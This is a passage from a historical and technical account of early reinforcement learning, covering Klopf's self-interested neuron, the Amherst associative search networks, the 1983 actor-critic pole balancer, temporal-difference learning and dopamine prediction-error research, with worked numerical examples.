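Δwᵢ(t) = Δy(t) × Σⱼ cⱼ |wᵢ(t − j)| Δxᵢ(t − j)

Here Δy is the latest change in the neuron's firing rate, and Δxᵢ is an earlier change in the signal at synapse i. Only increases in that signal count. The sum usually covers five half-second steps, and the constants cⱼ make the most recent step count most. Suppose a signal rises by 1 at a synapse with a weight of 0.2, and the neuron's firing rate rises by 0.6 half a second later. If c₁ is 0.5, the weight increases by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.06.

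This rule abandons much of Klopf's 1972 idea that neurons seek pleasure. A synapse can change even if its signal did not make the neuron fire, and the neuron learns to predict changes in its input, whereas in 1972 it learned from what followed its own firing. Klopf did not equate excitation with reward in the new model, and he argued that learning without any evaluation from the environment is fundamental to natural intelligence. He thought operant conditioning probably grows out of simpler Pavlovian conditioning.

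The new model reproduced many results from experiments on Pavlovian conditioning, including S-shaped learning curves. Klopf acknowledged that results from whole animals cannot rigorously test a theory about single neurons, because the rest of the brain also affects those results. He wrote that a proper test would have to control and record the signals reaching one neuron, record its firing, and measure how its synapses changed.

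### What would show that a neuron pursues a goal?

*Evidence for a neural law of effect*, published by Athalye, Santos and colleagues in 2018, describes an experiment in which mice were rewarded for activity in their own brains. The researchers recorded from neurons in the motor cortex, which helps to control movement. Whenever a chosen pattern of activity appeared, they used light to stimulate neurons deep in the brain that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. The mice came to produce the pattern more often, and the way the recorded neurons fired together gradually changed to match it more closely.

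This is good evidence that reward can select patterns of activity in groups of neurons, much as it selected movements in Thorndike's cats. It does not show that each neuron was pursuing something for itself. The reward came from dopamine neurons elsewhere in the brain, whereas in Klopf's theory a neuron's reward is its own excitation. And it may have been the mouse that sought the stimulation, while its neurons changed as it learned.

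A recent theory comes closer to treating the single neuron as an agent. *The neuron as a direct data-driven controller* (Moore, Genkin and colleagues, 2024) models a neuron as a device that uses its output to steer its surroundings, which include other neurons and, through the body, the outside world, towards a desired state. The neuron receives feedback on the effect of its output through its incoming signals. This keeps Klopf's idea that a neuron learns from the consequences of its firing, but steering towards a desired state is closer to Ashby's view than to Klopf's, in which the neuron seeks a maximum. The model accounts for several known features of neurons, such as how the relative timing of signals affects whether synapses strengthen or weaken. This makes it plausible, but other models may explain the same features without giving the neuron a goal.

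To test Klopf's theory directly, an experimenter would need to make excitation depend on the firing of one neuron, preferably one isolated from the rest of the brain. A second neuron would receive the same excitation at the same times, whether or not it fired. If only the first neuron came to fire more often, the link between firing and excitation must have mattered. The experimenter would also have to show that the reward was the excitation itself and not a chemical released along with it.

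Even this result would show only that a neuron can learn from reward. A neuron that pursues excitation as a goal should also change its behaviour when there is a better way to get it. If an experimenter arranged for firing to bring a little excitation and silence to bring much more, such a neuron should learn to stay silent. Klopf's 1972 neuron would keep firing, because no synapses are eligible to change when excitation follows silence.

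## The Amherst project, 1977 to 1980: from self-interested neurons to a separate reward signal

Klopf had left some details of his neuron open, so finding out how such a unit would behave required simulations. The US Air Force funded them through its Office of Scientific Research and its Avionics Laboratory in Ohio, under a contract that ran from September 1977 to August 1980. Nico Spinelli, William Kilmer and Michael Arbib directed the work at Amherst as principal investigators, and Barto and Sutton wrote the final report of more than 500 pages.

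The project was meant to find out whether engineers could use goal-seeking components to build machines that understand images, recognise speech and make decisions. Barto and Sutton asked whether anyone had already studied components like Klopf's, and whether such components could together pursue goals that none could reach alone. Many researchers believed that earlier learning rules had already captured the law of effect, with little success. Barto and Sutton came to doubt this and concluded that researchers had studied rules like Klopf's very little.

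The work continued after 1980. Charles Anderson, who wrote much of the project's simulation software, completed a dissertation at Amherst (Anderson, 1986), in which he acknowledges funding from the same Air Force contract and two later ones.

### A unit that rewards itself

The team's first formal version of Klopf's unit dates from autumn 1977. It kept his eligibility and zerosetting, but its weights could fall as well as rise. In most later versions a weight could also change sign, which would turn an excitatory synapse into an inhibitory one. Barto and Sutton admitted that this was hard to defend physiologically, but they allowed it because it kept the mathematics simple.

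One of their main tests checked what a unit did when its firing had no effect on its inputs. Such a unit has nothing useful to learn about firing, so its weights should stay roughly constant, but most early versions failed this test.

To see why, suppose a unit has two synapses, A and B, which take turns delivering a signal of strength 1. Random noise makes the unit fire at every step. After each firing, the weight of the synapse that was active changes by half the input that arrives next, but always stays between −1 and 1. A's weight starts at 0 and B's, by chance, at 0.02. The table shows the weights after each round, in which A and B each have one turn. The last two columns show the weights under the repaired rule, explained below.

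| Round | A, level as reward | B, level as reward | A, change as reward | B, change as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.057 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.189 | 0.242 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 9 | 0.834 | 1.000 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

When the level of input is the reward, both weights reach their limit after ten rounds, even though firing never affects what the unit receives. B's small positive weight rewards A, A's larger weight then rewards B, and both weights keep growing. If B's weight had started at −0.02, both weights would have fallen until the unit hardly ever fired. Zerosetting doesn't help, because A is silent when B delivers the reward.

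The team considered measuring excitation relative to its average, so that only above-average excitation would count as reward. This would stop the weights from all drifting in the same direction. But if slightly above-average excitation regularly followed a signal, that signal's weight would still climb to its limit, so the weight would show that the reward was better than average but not by how much.

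The lasting fix was to reward the change in input instead of its level. In the example, the reward after each firing becomes the new input minus the previous one. The weights settle at about 0.013, and the chance fluctuation dies out.

The new rule also lets each weight settle at a sensible value. Suppose an outside input of 0.8 always arrives just after A's signal. With level as reward, A's weight rises by 0.4 each time until it reaches the limit. An outside input of 0.1 would take it to the same limit, only more slowly. With change as reward, A's weight rises from 0 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, then levels off at 0.8. By then A's own signal already brings the input to 0.8, so there is no further rise to reward. The weight has become a prediction of how much excitation will follow, an idea that led towards temporal-difference learning.

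Steady excitation no longer brought any reward, so the team could drop zerosetting, which they also had other reasons to abandon. Most neurons probably fire more often than once every 400 milliseconds, in which case zerosetting would almost never leave a synapse eligible. It also ruled out learning at very short delays, although animals learn best when the reward is immediate. Animal experiments gave some support to rewarding change, since the end of a punishment usually strengthens whatever the animal did just before.

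But the repair changed the unit's goal. Klopf's 1972 neuron is rewarded for staying excited, whereas this unit is rewarded only while its excitation is rising. If its excitation rises by 0.8, it receives a reward of 0.8, and when its excitation falls back to the starting level, it receives −0.8. Klopf made a similar change in his 1988 model.

### Food that loses its effect

Generalized reinforcement, in which any input can act as a reward, still had two problems. One concerned signals such as the taste of food, which have to stay rewarding even when no further reward follows.

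Under some of the new rules, a signal loses weight if nothing follows it, because the unit's input drops when the signal ends. A bell that is no longer followed by food should lose weight this way, but food itself should not. The team therefore fixed the weights of primary rewards such as food so that learning could not change them.

A copy of the signal can undo this. Suppose the taste of food arrives at a fixed synapse with a weight of 0.8, and the same signal also arrives at an ordinary synapse whose weight starts at 0. When the taste ends, the unit's input drops by 0.8, and the ordinary weight falls by half of that, to −0.4. The next time, the total input is only 0.4, so the weight falls by 0.2, to −0.6. It then falls to −0.7 and approaches −0.8, where the two synapses cancel each other out and the food has no effect on the unit. Barto and Sutton suspected that fixing the weights would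 never be a complete solution, and that primary rewards needed a special place in the learning rule.

The other problem arises when a unit should stay silent. If excitation is the reward for silence, the reward itself makes the unit fire. Barto and Sutton thought a unit could learn to stay silent this way only with difficulty and long training. In some simple simulations, their best version of Klopf's unit did worse than units that received reward separately from their other inputs. They called this evidence "hardly conclusive" because the task did not test the special abilities of Klopf's unit.

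### A reserved input for reward

The separate input carries a number, z, which Barto and Sutton called the payoff. It affects only how the weights change, and neither excites nor inhibits the unit.

They wrote that they had gradually realised how much of Klopf's unit did not depend on generalized reinforcement. A unit with an input reserved for reward could still learn from the consequences of its firing and learn to respond differently to different inputs. It still used a form of eligibility, so that reward affected only the synapses active when the unit acted.

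A drawback of the change was that the simplest units with a reserved input, unlike Klopf's unit, cannot turn a neutral signal into a secondary reward. Barto and Sutton kept working on both kinds of unit and presented the reserved input as the simpler case rather than a refutation of Klopf.

The change greatly affected whose purpose the reward expresses, though. In Klopf's theory, a neuron's reward is its own excitation, which depends partly on its own weights. A unit with an input reserved for reward learns to increase a number that comes from outside it, and the unit does not determine what that number represents.

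The unit adds up its weighted inputs and a random number. Its output is 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise, so the random number makes it try both outputs from time to time. Each weight then changes by

Δwᵢ = c × (change in payoff) × (change in output just before) × xᵢ

where xᵢ is the signal at synapse i when the unit acted, and c sets the speed of learning. Suppose c is 0.03 and xᵢ is 1. If the unit switches on and the payoff then rises by 1, the weight rises by 0.03, which makes the unit more likely to be on when the same signal returns. If the payoff falls by 1 instead, the weight falls by 0.03. If the unit switches off and the payoff falls by 1, the product of the two changes is positive, so the weight rises and the unit becomes more likely to be on.

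Without xᵢ, this is essentially the rule of ALOPEX, a system that Harth and Tzanakou described in 1974. ALOPEX can find the best output, but it cannot learn that different situations require different outputs. In Thorndike's terms, ALOPEX selects, and adding xᵢ lets the unit connect the selected output to a situation.

### Nine units with one score

Barto and Sutton combined several of these units into an associative search network. Other associative memories of the time stored pairs of patterns that a teacher presented together, so that one pattern would later recall the other. The associative search network receives only the first pattern, which describes a situation, and must find the best response itself. Every unit receives the same payoff.

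In one simulation, the network had eight inputs and nine units, which together could produce 512 responses. It faced two situations in turn, for ten steps each. The payoff was the number of units that were correctly on minus the number that were wrongly on. The best possible payoff was 6 in one situation and 5 in the other, while random responses would have earned 1.5 and 0.5 on average. The network learned to earn the best payoff in both situations, although it never received a correct pattern to copy.

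To get this result, the experimenters had to switch off learning briefly whenever the situation changed. When they left it on, the network still fell short after 500 steps. This happened because the best possible payoff drops from 6 to 5 when the second situation replaces the first, so units that had just switched to the right output received a penalty.

Adding a unit called a predictor solved the problem without this help. The predictor learned what payoff to expect in each situation, and the other units compared the actual payoff with that expectation. If the predictor expects a payoff of 5 in the second situation and the network earns 5, the weights stay the same. Michie's noughts-and-crosses program had similarly compared each result with an average of past results, but it used a single average for all situations.

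A larger network, with 25 units and more than 33 million possible responses, also learned the best response to each of four overlapping situations. The experimenters then added random noise to the input for one situation. The network's first response resembled the correct pattern, and it used the payoff to correct the remaining errors.

Each of these units had to learn from a score that also depended on the others. At the start of learning, a unit in the larger network raises the payoff by 1 when it correctly switches on. If the other 24 units are choosing at random, they typically move the payoff up or down by about 3.5. It is therefore hard to detect a unit's effect from a single trial, but over many trials the effects of the other units average out.

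The tasks were also easy because a unit's best output did not depend on what the others were doing, so correcting any one unit's output improved the score. Barto and Sutton did not claim that such a payoff was difficult to maximize. They conjectured that the network could solve harder problems if the payoff had no false peaks and a weighted sum of the inputs could separate the situations in which each unit should be on from those in which it should be off.

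### Walking to a tree that has gone

In another experiment, a network controlled a simulated creature's movements. The creature lived on a plane with a tree in the middle and four other landmarks to the north, south, east and west. Each had its own smell, which weakened with distance. The smell of the tree was the payoff, and the other smells were neutral. Four units moved the creature north, south, east or west.

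The creature could have found the tree without learning anything lasting. It could have kept going while the smell of the tree got stronger and tried another direction when the smell got weaker, which is how some bacteria find food. But the network also learned from each step. If a step south made the smell of the tree stronger, the network strengthened the connections to the "south" unit from the landmarks the creature could smell. Since the northern landmark smelled strongest in the north, its smell came to move the creature south.

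After about 800 steps, the experimenters removed the tree and put the creature in a place it had never visited. It went directly to where the tree had been and stayed nearby.

Barto and Sutton also exchanged the eastern and western landmarks while the tree was still there. At first the creature walked away from the tree, following directions that were now wrong. The tree's smell weakened as the creature moved away, which changed the weights, and it learned the new arrangement. They pointed out that without the tree's smell, the creature would not have relearned anything.

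The creature's learning was useful when the payoff was unreliable. With random noise added to the smell of the tree, the creature had trouble finding the tree at first. After 1,107 steps it could use the landmarks to go there directly, although the smell was as noisy as before. Barto and Sutton had not tried to find the best way to follow a noisy smell without landmarks, so this doesn't show that the network beats every simpler method.

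The walk to the missing tree shows that behaviour can continue after the reward that produced it is gone. Someone who saw only that walk might conclude that the creature's goal was a spot between four landmarks. The weights contained directions to the spot but did not represent the tree's smell as the reason for going there.

Barto and Sutton also built a network that could predict the results of its actions and choose by comparing the predictions. They based its task on an experiment with rats in a T-shaped maze. A rat first explores the maze without food, finding a red box on the right and a green box on the left. The experimenters then carry the boxes to another room, where they feed the rat in the red box and shock it in the green one. When the rat returns to the maze, it usually turns right, although it has never received food for doing so. Making this choice requires something like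 Tolman's map. A learner that can predict "right leads to red" and "red leads to food" can combine the two predictions, as the network did in a simple form.

### From preferences to a number

The goal in the network experiments was to maximize one number, but Barto and Sutton's general account of goals started from an order of preference among inputs. They defined the best response as one that leads to the most preferred input available, whereas control engineers often describe a system by the correct output for each situation. Barto and Sutton's definition covers both a thermostat, which prefers one temperature reading, and a unit that always prefers more excitation.

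This order can be incomplete when there are several separate measures, such as speed and safety. Barto and Sutton wrote that the problem becomes an ordinary one if the measures can be combined into a single useful one, and that otherwise the meaning of "best" depends on the application. They set these cases aside for most of the analysis. So at this stage they used a single number to simplify the problem, and did not claim that every goal could take that form.

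A numerical reward also contains more information than a ranking of outcomes, and the learning rule uses it. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 4, while another gives 0 or 6 with equal probability. A unit that raises its average reward will favour the first action, because the second averages only 3. If every reward is cubed, the ranking stays the same, but the averages become 64 and 108, so the unit will favour the second action. A designer who has only ranked the outcomes has therefore not yet decided how the system should behave when outcomes are uncertain.

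The designer also chooses the source of the payoff. If the experimenters had used the smell of the northern landmark as the payoff, the same network would have learned to go north.

A person can direct a goal-seeking system without changing its preferences. Skinner got rats to press a lever by rewarding them with food, which they already wanted. Whoever controls the inputs of a reward-seeking machine can likewise use it for their own purposes, provided the machine has no easier way to get its reward.

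Near the end of their account of the learning rules, Barto and Sutton proposed a harder problem, in which a system's actions affect what situation it faces next. An action may then bring a high payoff immediately but lead to a long period of low payoffs. To judge such actions, they suggested adding the payoffs received so far to those still expected. They observed that their associative search unit in effect treats the expected payoffs as zero. It therefore cannot learn that a situation is worth reaching when a reward usually follows it.

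### Can selfish parts serve a common goal?

Conflicting preferences are harder to ignore in a network if each unit has its own preferences. Klopf had proposed that goal-seeking parts could form a goal-seeking whole. Barto and Sutton thought this was most likely to work if the parts needed little help from their surroundings and could use a lot of information.

Barto and Sutton argued that each unit's surroundings consist largely of other units. If these pursue their own goals, they cannot always be helpful, and they don't supply the correct answers that a perceptron needs. A unit that can learn from occasional and unreliable evaluations is more likely to succeed in these surroundings. This is a good reason to make the units robust, but it does not show that robust units will work together. Barto and Sutton acknowledged that they could not prove their conjecture.

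They turned to game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. One of their examples was the aggressive driving common in large cities. Suppose two drivers each score 3 if both are courteous and 2 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that driver scores 4 and the courteous one scores 1. Each driver does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this outcome an equilibrium because neither driver can gain by changing alone.

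Both drivers would gain by agreeing to be courteous, but each would then be tempted to break the agreement. Barto and Sutton used "cooperation" to mean any arrangement that makes the players' actions depend on one another, and noted that it always requires communication. They thought that units in a network could cooperate if they exchanged enough signals. The units would also have to discover the payoffs by playing repeatedly, whereas classical game theory assumes that players know them all in advance.

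A group of players who coordinate in this way is a coalition. Barto and Sutton discussed coalitions together with cell assemblies, Hebb's term for groups of neurons that become active together because they excite one another. Under Klopf's theory, a coalition might form without any agreement. If two neurons excite each other, each rewards the other for firing, and their connections grow stronger. But such a coalition could last without helping the animal, much as synapses A and B strengthened each other in the earlier example.

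The associative search network avoids conflict by giving every unit the same payoff. If the two drivers each received their combined score, two courteous drivers would get 6 each, a mixed pair 5 each and two aggressive drivers 4 each. Each driver would then do better by being courteous, whatever the other did. Game theorists call a group with identical interests a team. The network's success is therefore evidence about teams, and does not show that neurons with separate payoffs would cooperate. Its units are self-interested only in the sense that each adjusts its own weights to raise the common score.

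A team can still get stuck. Suppose two units earn 2 if both are on, 1 if both are off, and 0 if only one is on. If both are off, either unit lowers the payoff by switching on alone. Both might switch on together by chance, but this becomes less likely as more units have to change at once.

In 1985 Barto extended the idea to layered networks, in which some units affect the outcome only through other units. Every unit again learned from the same reward. These networks could learn responses that a single layer of these units cannot represent, such as switching on when exactly one of two inputs is active. Researchers have continued to study networks of small reinforcement learners that share a reward, sometimes calling them coagent networks.

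Most neural networks today learn by backpropagation, which became popular in the late 1980s. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error in the network's output. A single backward pass gives every weight its own correction, whereas a unit that learns from a shared reward has to estimate its effect on that reward over many trials. In a network of a million units with the kind of payoff described above, a unit would have to average over about 500,000 trials before the noise from the other units shrank to the size of its own effect.

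The success of backpropagation counts most against the project's boldest claim. In the foreword to the report, Spinelli wrote that it seemed "highly probable" that only goal-seeking components would make it possible to understand abilities such as image understanding. Networks trained by backpropagation now recognise images and speech, which were among the project's original targets, though their units have no goals of their own. Building such a network may not amount to understanding the ability, but the project also set out to find components for building machines.

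A better defence is that backpropagation requires a way to calculate how the error depends on each weight, which a reward alone does not provide. If the payoff depends on an opponent's next move or a customer's opinion, a program usually cannot continue that calculation through them. It has to try actions and see what payoff they bring, as the Amherst units did.

This argument supports learning from reward, but it doesn't show that every unit must do so separately. A whole network can try an action, receive one reward, and then use backpropagation to adjust the units that produced the action. Much of modern reinforcement learning works this way, and there it makes more sense to attribute the pursuit of reward to the network than to its individual units.

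The case for reward-seeking units is stronger for brains, because researchers still disagree about whether neurons can do anything like a backward pass. A chemical such as dopamine can reach many neurons at once and might give them all a similar evaluation. But that would resemble the Amherst units' reserved input more than Klopf's original proposal.

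## The pole balancer of 1983, temporal-difference learning and dopamine

The Amherst units could not handle actions that cause harm later by leading to a bad situation. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) described a system that can. Like BOXES, it must balance a pole on a cart with only a failure signal as feedback, and it uses 162 boxes.

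They were more interested in networks than in poles. They argued that a unit in a network faces a learning problem at least as difficult as balancing a pole. Such a unit often affects the outside world only through other units, so the effects of its actions come back late and mixed with the effects of theirs.

### One element to push and one to predict

BOXES learned only when the pole fell, so it learned less often as it improved. Politis and Licata (1983), in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*, noted this weakness when they rebuilt the 1983 system for the Air Force. That system learns at every step, because one of its two elements predicts failure and any change in the prediction serves as feedback.

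The input xᵢ is 1 for the box the system is in and 0 for all the others. The associative search element, now usually called the actor, chooses the push. It adds up wᵢxᵢ over all the boxes, adds a little random noise, and pushes right (y = +1) if the total is zero or more and left (y = −1) otherwise. The adaptive critic element, or critic, adds up vᵢxᵢ to get a prediction p. The failure signal r is −1 on failure and 0 the rest of the time. At each step the critic computes

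δₜ = rₜ + γpₜ − pₜ₋₁

with γ = 0.95 and a prediction of 0 once the system has failed. This is the temporal-difference error from the corridor example. It is positive if the outlook has improved and negative if it has become worse. Both elements use it to change their weights:

Δwᵢ = 1000 × δ × eᵢ

Δvᵢ = 0.5 × δ × x̄ᵢ

The last term in each rule is an eligibility trace, which records how recently the system was in box i. The actor's trace also records which way it pushed. The traces change at every step:

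new eᵢ = 0.9 × old eᵢ + 0.1 × yxᵢ

new x̄ᵢ = 0.8 × old x̄ᵢ + 0.2 × xᵢ

Klopf had proposed that a synapse stays eligible for a few seconds. In the pole balancer, eligibility fades gradually, and the actor's trace halves about every seven steps.

### One failure, followed through the equations

Suppose all the weights start at 0 and the system passes through boxes A, B and C in three steps, pushing right, left and right. Then the pole falls. All the predictions were 0, so δ = −1 + 0 − 0 = −1.

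| Box | Push | Actor's trace | Change in push weight | Critic's trace | Change in prediction weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.081 | −81 | 0.128 | −0.064 |
| B | left | −0.090 | +90 | 0.160 | −0.080 |
| C | right | 0.100 | −100 | 0.200 | −0.100 |

The system will make the opposite push in all three boxes next time, because the random noise, around 0.01, is tiny compared with these weights. The push in B may have been good, but it gets almost as much blame as the last push.

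Suppose the next trial starts in a new box, D, and the system pushes right, which takes it into C. The pole is still up, but the prediction has fallen from 0 in D to −0.1 in C, so δ = 0 + 0.95 × (−0.1) − 0 = −0.095. The weight for D immediately changes by 1000 × (−0.095) × 0.1 = −9.5. The actor is now less likely to push right in D, although the pole has not fallen again.

The system now pushes left in C. Suppose this takes it to a box E with a prediction of 0. The error is 0 + 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1. The push weight for C goes from −100 to −110, which strengthens the tendency to push left there. D's trace has faded to 0.09, so its weight regains 1000 × 0.1 × 0.09 = 9. This cancels most of the penalty, because the system can now get out of the danger that the push in D led to.

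Traces alone could not achieve this over long delays. The simulation ran at 50 steps a second, and the actor's trace shrank to about half a percent of its original size after one second. If a push made the pole certain to fall two seconds later, almost none of the push's trace remained when the pole fell. The critic made up for this by passing its prediction backward from box to box over many trials.

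### How well it balanced

Barto and colleagues gave BOXES and their own system ten runs each, with up to 100 trials in a run. By the end, BOXES was balancing the pole for about 4,000 steps (80 seconds) on average, and the new system for more than 60,000 (over 20 minutes). Michie and Chambers had reported 72,000 steps for BOXES after 600 trials, so the comparison is mainly evidence that the new system learned faster.

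Politis and Licata confirmed that the method works, but they also found an error in the Massachusetts program. Once they had corrected it, the pole hit its limits within a single time step, and the system could not learn. They solved this by lengthening the pole from 0.25 metres to 10. In a typical run, their system then balanced it for more than 10,000 steps on the 28th trial. It had entered only 78 of the 162 boxes by then, and it kept returning to the same few.

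A long pole falls slowly and is easier to balance, so their results are better evidence for the learning rules than for the original balancing times. The method also depended on frequent pushes. It learned well when they were 0.025 or 0.05 seconds apart and slowly at 0.15 seconds, but failed to learn at 0.2 seconds.

Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *POLE BALANCING ON A REAL RIG USING A REINFORCEMENT LEARNING CONTROLLER*, avoided simulation errors by having the system learn on a real pendulum in real time. It improved with practice.

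The results are harder to judge against those of other methods. Geva and Sitte (1993), in *Performance of temporal differences and reinforcement learning in the cart-pole experiment*, pointed out that most neural-network methods lacked the standard performance measures needed for such a comparison. Pole balancing is also easier than it looks. A controller can do it by multiplying each of the four measurements by a weight and pushing according to the sign of the total, and a random search finds suitable weights fairly quickly. But such a controller is built on the assumption that one simple formula covers every situation, whereas the 1983 system had to learn a push for each box separately.

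### Why a rat ignores the light

The critic came out of research on Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal precedes an outcome such as food or a shock. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin gave rats 16 trials in which a shock followed a noise. He then gave them eight trials in which the same shock followed the noise and a light together. When he presented the light alone, the rats showed almost no fear. Other rats, which had received only the eight trials with both signals, were very afraid of the light.

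Kamin measured fear by how much a signal made the rats stop pressing a lever for food. On his scale, 0.5 means the signal had no effect and 0 means the rats stopped completely. The first group scored about 0.45 and the second about 0.05. He called the effect blocking. The two groups had experienced the light and the shock together equally often, so the pairing alone cannot explain the difference. Kamin suggested that animals learn about an outcome only if it surprises them, and the first group had already learned to expect the shock after the noise.

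Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula in 1972. If Vᵢ is the strength of signal i, then after each trial in which the signal was present

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − V)

Here V is the combined strength of all the signals present, λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and αᵢ and β depend on how noticeable the signal and the outcome are. The difference λ − V measures how surprising the outcome is.

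Suppose λ is 1 and αᵢβ is 0.2 for both signals. After 16 trials with the noise alone, its strength is 0.97, which leaves a surprise of only 0.03 for the trials with both signals. The light ends up with a strength of 0.01. Without the first 16 trials, the two signals share the whole surprise, and the light reaches 0.49.

This is essentially the ADALINE's error-correction rule, as Sutton and Barto pointed out in 1981. A system that predicts an outcome can learn from corrections without a teacher, because the outcome soon supplies the right answer. The pole balancer therefore combines the two kinds of learning that the Amherst researchers had tried hard to keep separate, since its critic learns from corrections and its actor learns from evaluations.

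The Rescorla-Wagner model treats each trial as a single event, so it cannot explain why timing matters within a trial. It also makes the wrong prediction when one signal predicts another. Pavlov had found that once a dog had learned that a metronome precedes food, a black square shown just before the metronome could also come to make the dog salivate, even though no food followed on those trials. In the model, λ is 0 on those trials because no food arrives, while V is high, so the square should acquire a negative strength.

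### From trials to moments

In 1981 Sutton and Barto proposed a model that changes its weights at every moment:

Δwᵢ = c × (yₜ − yₜ₋₁) × x̄ᵢ

Here y is the sum of the weighted signals and the outcome, and x̄ᵢ is again a fading trace of the signal. The Amherst project had already used the change in a unit's input as reward, but in this model a weight can change whether or not the unit has fired.

The model explains Pavlov's result with the square. When the metronome starts, its weight raises y while the trace of the square is still present, so the square's weight increases. The model also explains why an animal learns nothing from a signal that starts at the same moment as the outcome, since the signal has no trace yet.

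The model still handled the end of the outcome badly. If food adds 1 to y, the change in y is +1 when the food arrives and −1 when it ends. A signal that stays on throughout the food can have a larger trace at the end than at the beginning, and its weight then falls more than it rose. The model can therefore predict the opposite of conditioning in cases where animals learn the association.

Sutton's temporal-difference method, developed in his 1984 dissertation and described more generally in 1988, deals with this by separating the outcome from the prediction. In the formula for δ, reward counts at its full level and only the prediction enters as a change, so the end of the food no longer counts as a penalty. Barto and his co-authors (1990) later treated the model of conditioning as an engineering method for prediction and control.

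Sutton illustrated the method with a weather forecaster predicting whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The usual way to learn is to wait until Saturday and then correct both forecasts. On Tuesday, a temporal-difference learner can already raise its forecast for days like Monday towards 75%.

In the corridor example, the robot makes several runs and always moves forward. The reward at the door is 10, and γ is 0.9. All predictions start at 0, and each update moves a prediction halfway towards the next reward plus 0.9 times the next prediction. The example leaves out traces for simplicity.

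| Run | Error on leaving A | Error on leaving B | Error on leaving C | A afterwards | B afterwards | C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

In the first run the error occurs only at the door. It reaches B in the second run and A in the third, and eventually disappears from the corridor. With traces, all three predictions would have started to rise in the first run.

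Barto was surprised by how closely temporal-difference learning resembled dynamic programming, which usually computes values backward from the end of a problem. A learner cannot experience events backward, but it can get the same effect by going through them forward many times and updating each prediction from the next one.

Learning from later predictions can also be more accurate than waiting for the outcome. Sutton tested this in 1988 by having learners predict which end a random walk along a short row of positions would reach. He trained them on 100 sets of ten walks, and the method that relied entirely on final outcomes did worst. The end of a single walk is largely luck, while the prediction for the next position combines the results of several walks. But early in learning, the next prediction may be little more than a guess. Also, if two situations look the same to the learner, a wrong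 prediction for one will affect the other.

The method became much better known through TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed in the early 1990s. It combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network and came close to the level of the world's best players after more than a million games against itself. Tesauro put the number of possible states in backgammon at about 10²⁰. Barto estimated that conventional dynamic programming would have needed over 1,000 years on the fastest computers of the day to go through them once. TD-Gammon needed to learn only about positions that came up in play.

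### Acting on a forecast

In the 1983 system, a number from the critic replaces the reward in training the actor. The critic is part of the learning system, and the number depends on what the critic has learned so far. Minsky had worried that the values of such a device might drift. In the pole balancer, the failure signal limits this drift because the critic has to correct any prediction that does not match later events.

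The actor also cannot gain by repeatedly visiting promising situations. Suppose the corridor robot has learned the correct values and moves forward from B to C. The error is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. If it then goes back to B, the error is 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. If the robot were simply rewarded for being in a good cell, it might shuttle between the two. The temporal-difference error penalizes the step back, so the critic can evaluate every move without giving the robot a new goal.

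The system therefore works "for" something in two senses. Over many trials, learning tends to increase the return, but at any given moment the actor learns from a change in the forecast. Once the critic perfectly predicts a reward of 10, that reward no longer strengthens the robot's last step. A step that earns nothing is still strengthened if the outlook turns out better than predicted.

The pole balancer receives no reward for keeping the pole up. Jervis and Fallside described balancing as a by-product of avoiding the cost signal. The system has no test for success either, and Politis and Licata chose 10,000 steps as their own criterion for declaring that it had learned. They also gave the same learning rules a different purpose by changing what counted as failure. In one experiment, the system could raise or lower a number x, and it failed whenever x² increased. By trial 97 it had learned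 to take x from 3 to 0, where x² is smallest.

### Dopamine and unexpected juice

Sutton and Barto had based their predictor on animal behaviour, and a few years later researchers found a similar signal in animals' brains. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys learning simple tasks. In one task, the monkey earned a drop of fruit juice by reaching for a lever when a light came on.

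At first the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After training they fired in response to the light and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its normal rate around the time the monkey usually received it.

The corridor robot's errors follow the same pattern. Its first error is 10, at the door. Once it has learned the values, the only error occurs when a run starts without warning and the prediction jumps from 0 to the value of A. That error is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. If the door then brings no reward, the error there is 0 − 10 = −10.

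Montague, Dayan and colleagues had proposed such a role for dopamine and similar chemicals in the early 1990s, in *Using Aperiodic Reinforcement for Directed Self-Organization During Development*, which cited some of the earliest of these recordings. They reasoned that a small number of neurons with branches all over the brain can hardly send each cell its own signal, so they probably send a single number. In their model, connections change according to Hebb's rule, in proportion to the prediction error.

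They tested the idea on a simulated eye that received reward for moving and for bringing an object into the centre of its view. Unbalanced connections to the eye muscles first drove the eye into a corner, where it got stuck. The expected reward for moving did not come, so the connections weakened until they were balanced and the eye could move again. Once movement was fully predictable, the system learned nothing more from it and began to learn how to look at objects. One signal could therefore train two skills in turn, without a separate mechanism to switch between them.

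Two later experiments used Kamin's blocking design. In 2001 Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Schultz reported that monkeys' dopamine neurons responded much less to a picture if another picture had already predicted the juice. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons just as the animals received a reward they already expected. The rats then learned to associate a new signal with the reward, which blocking would normally have prevented. This experiment is important because the recordings alone could not show that dopamine affects learning.

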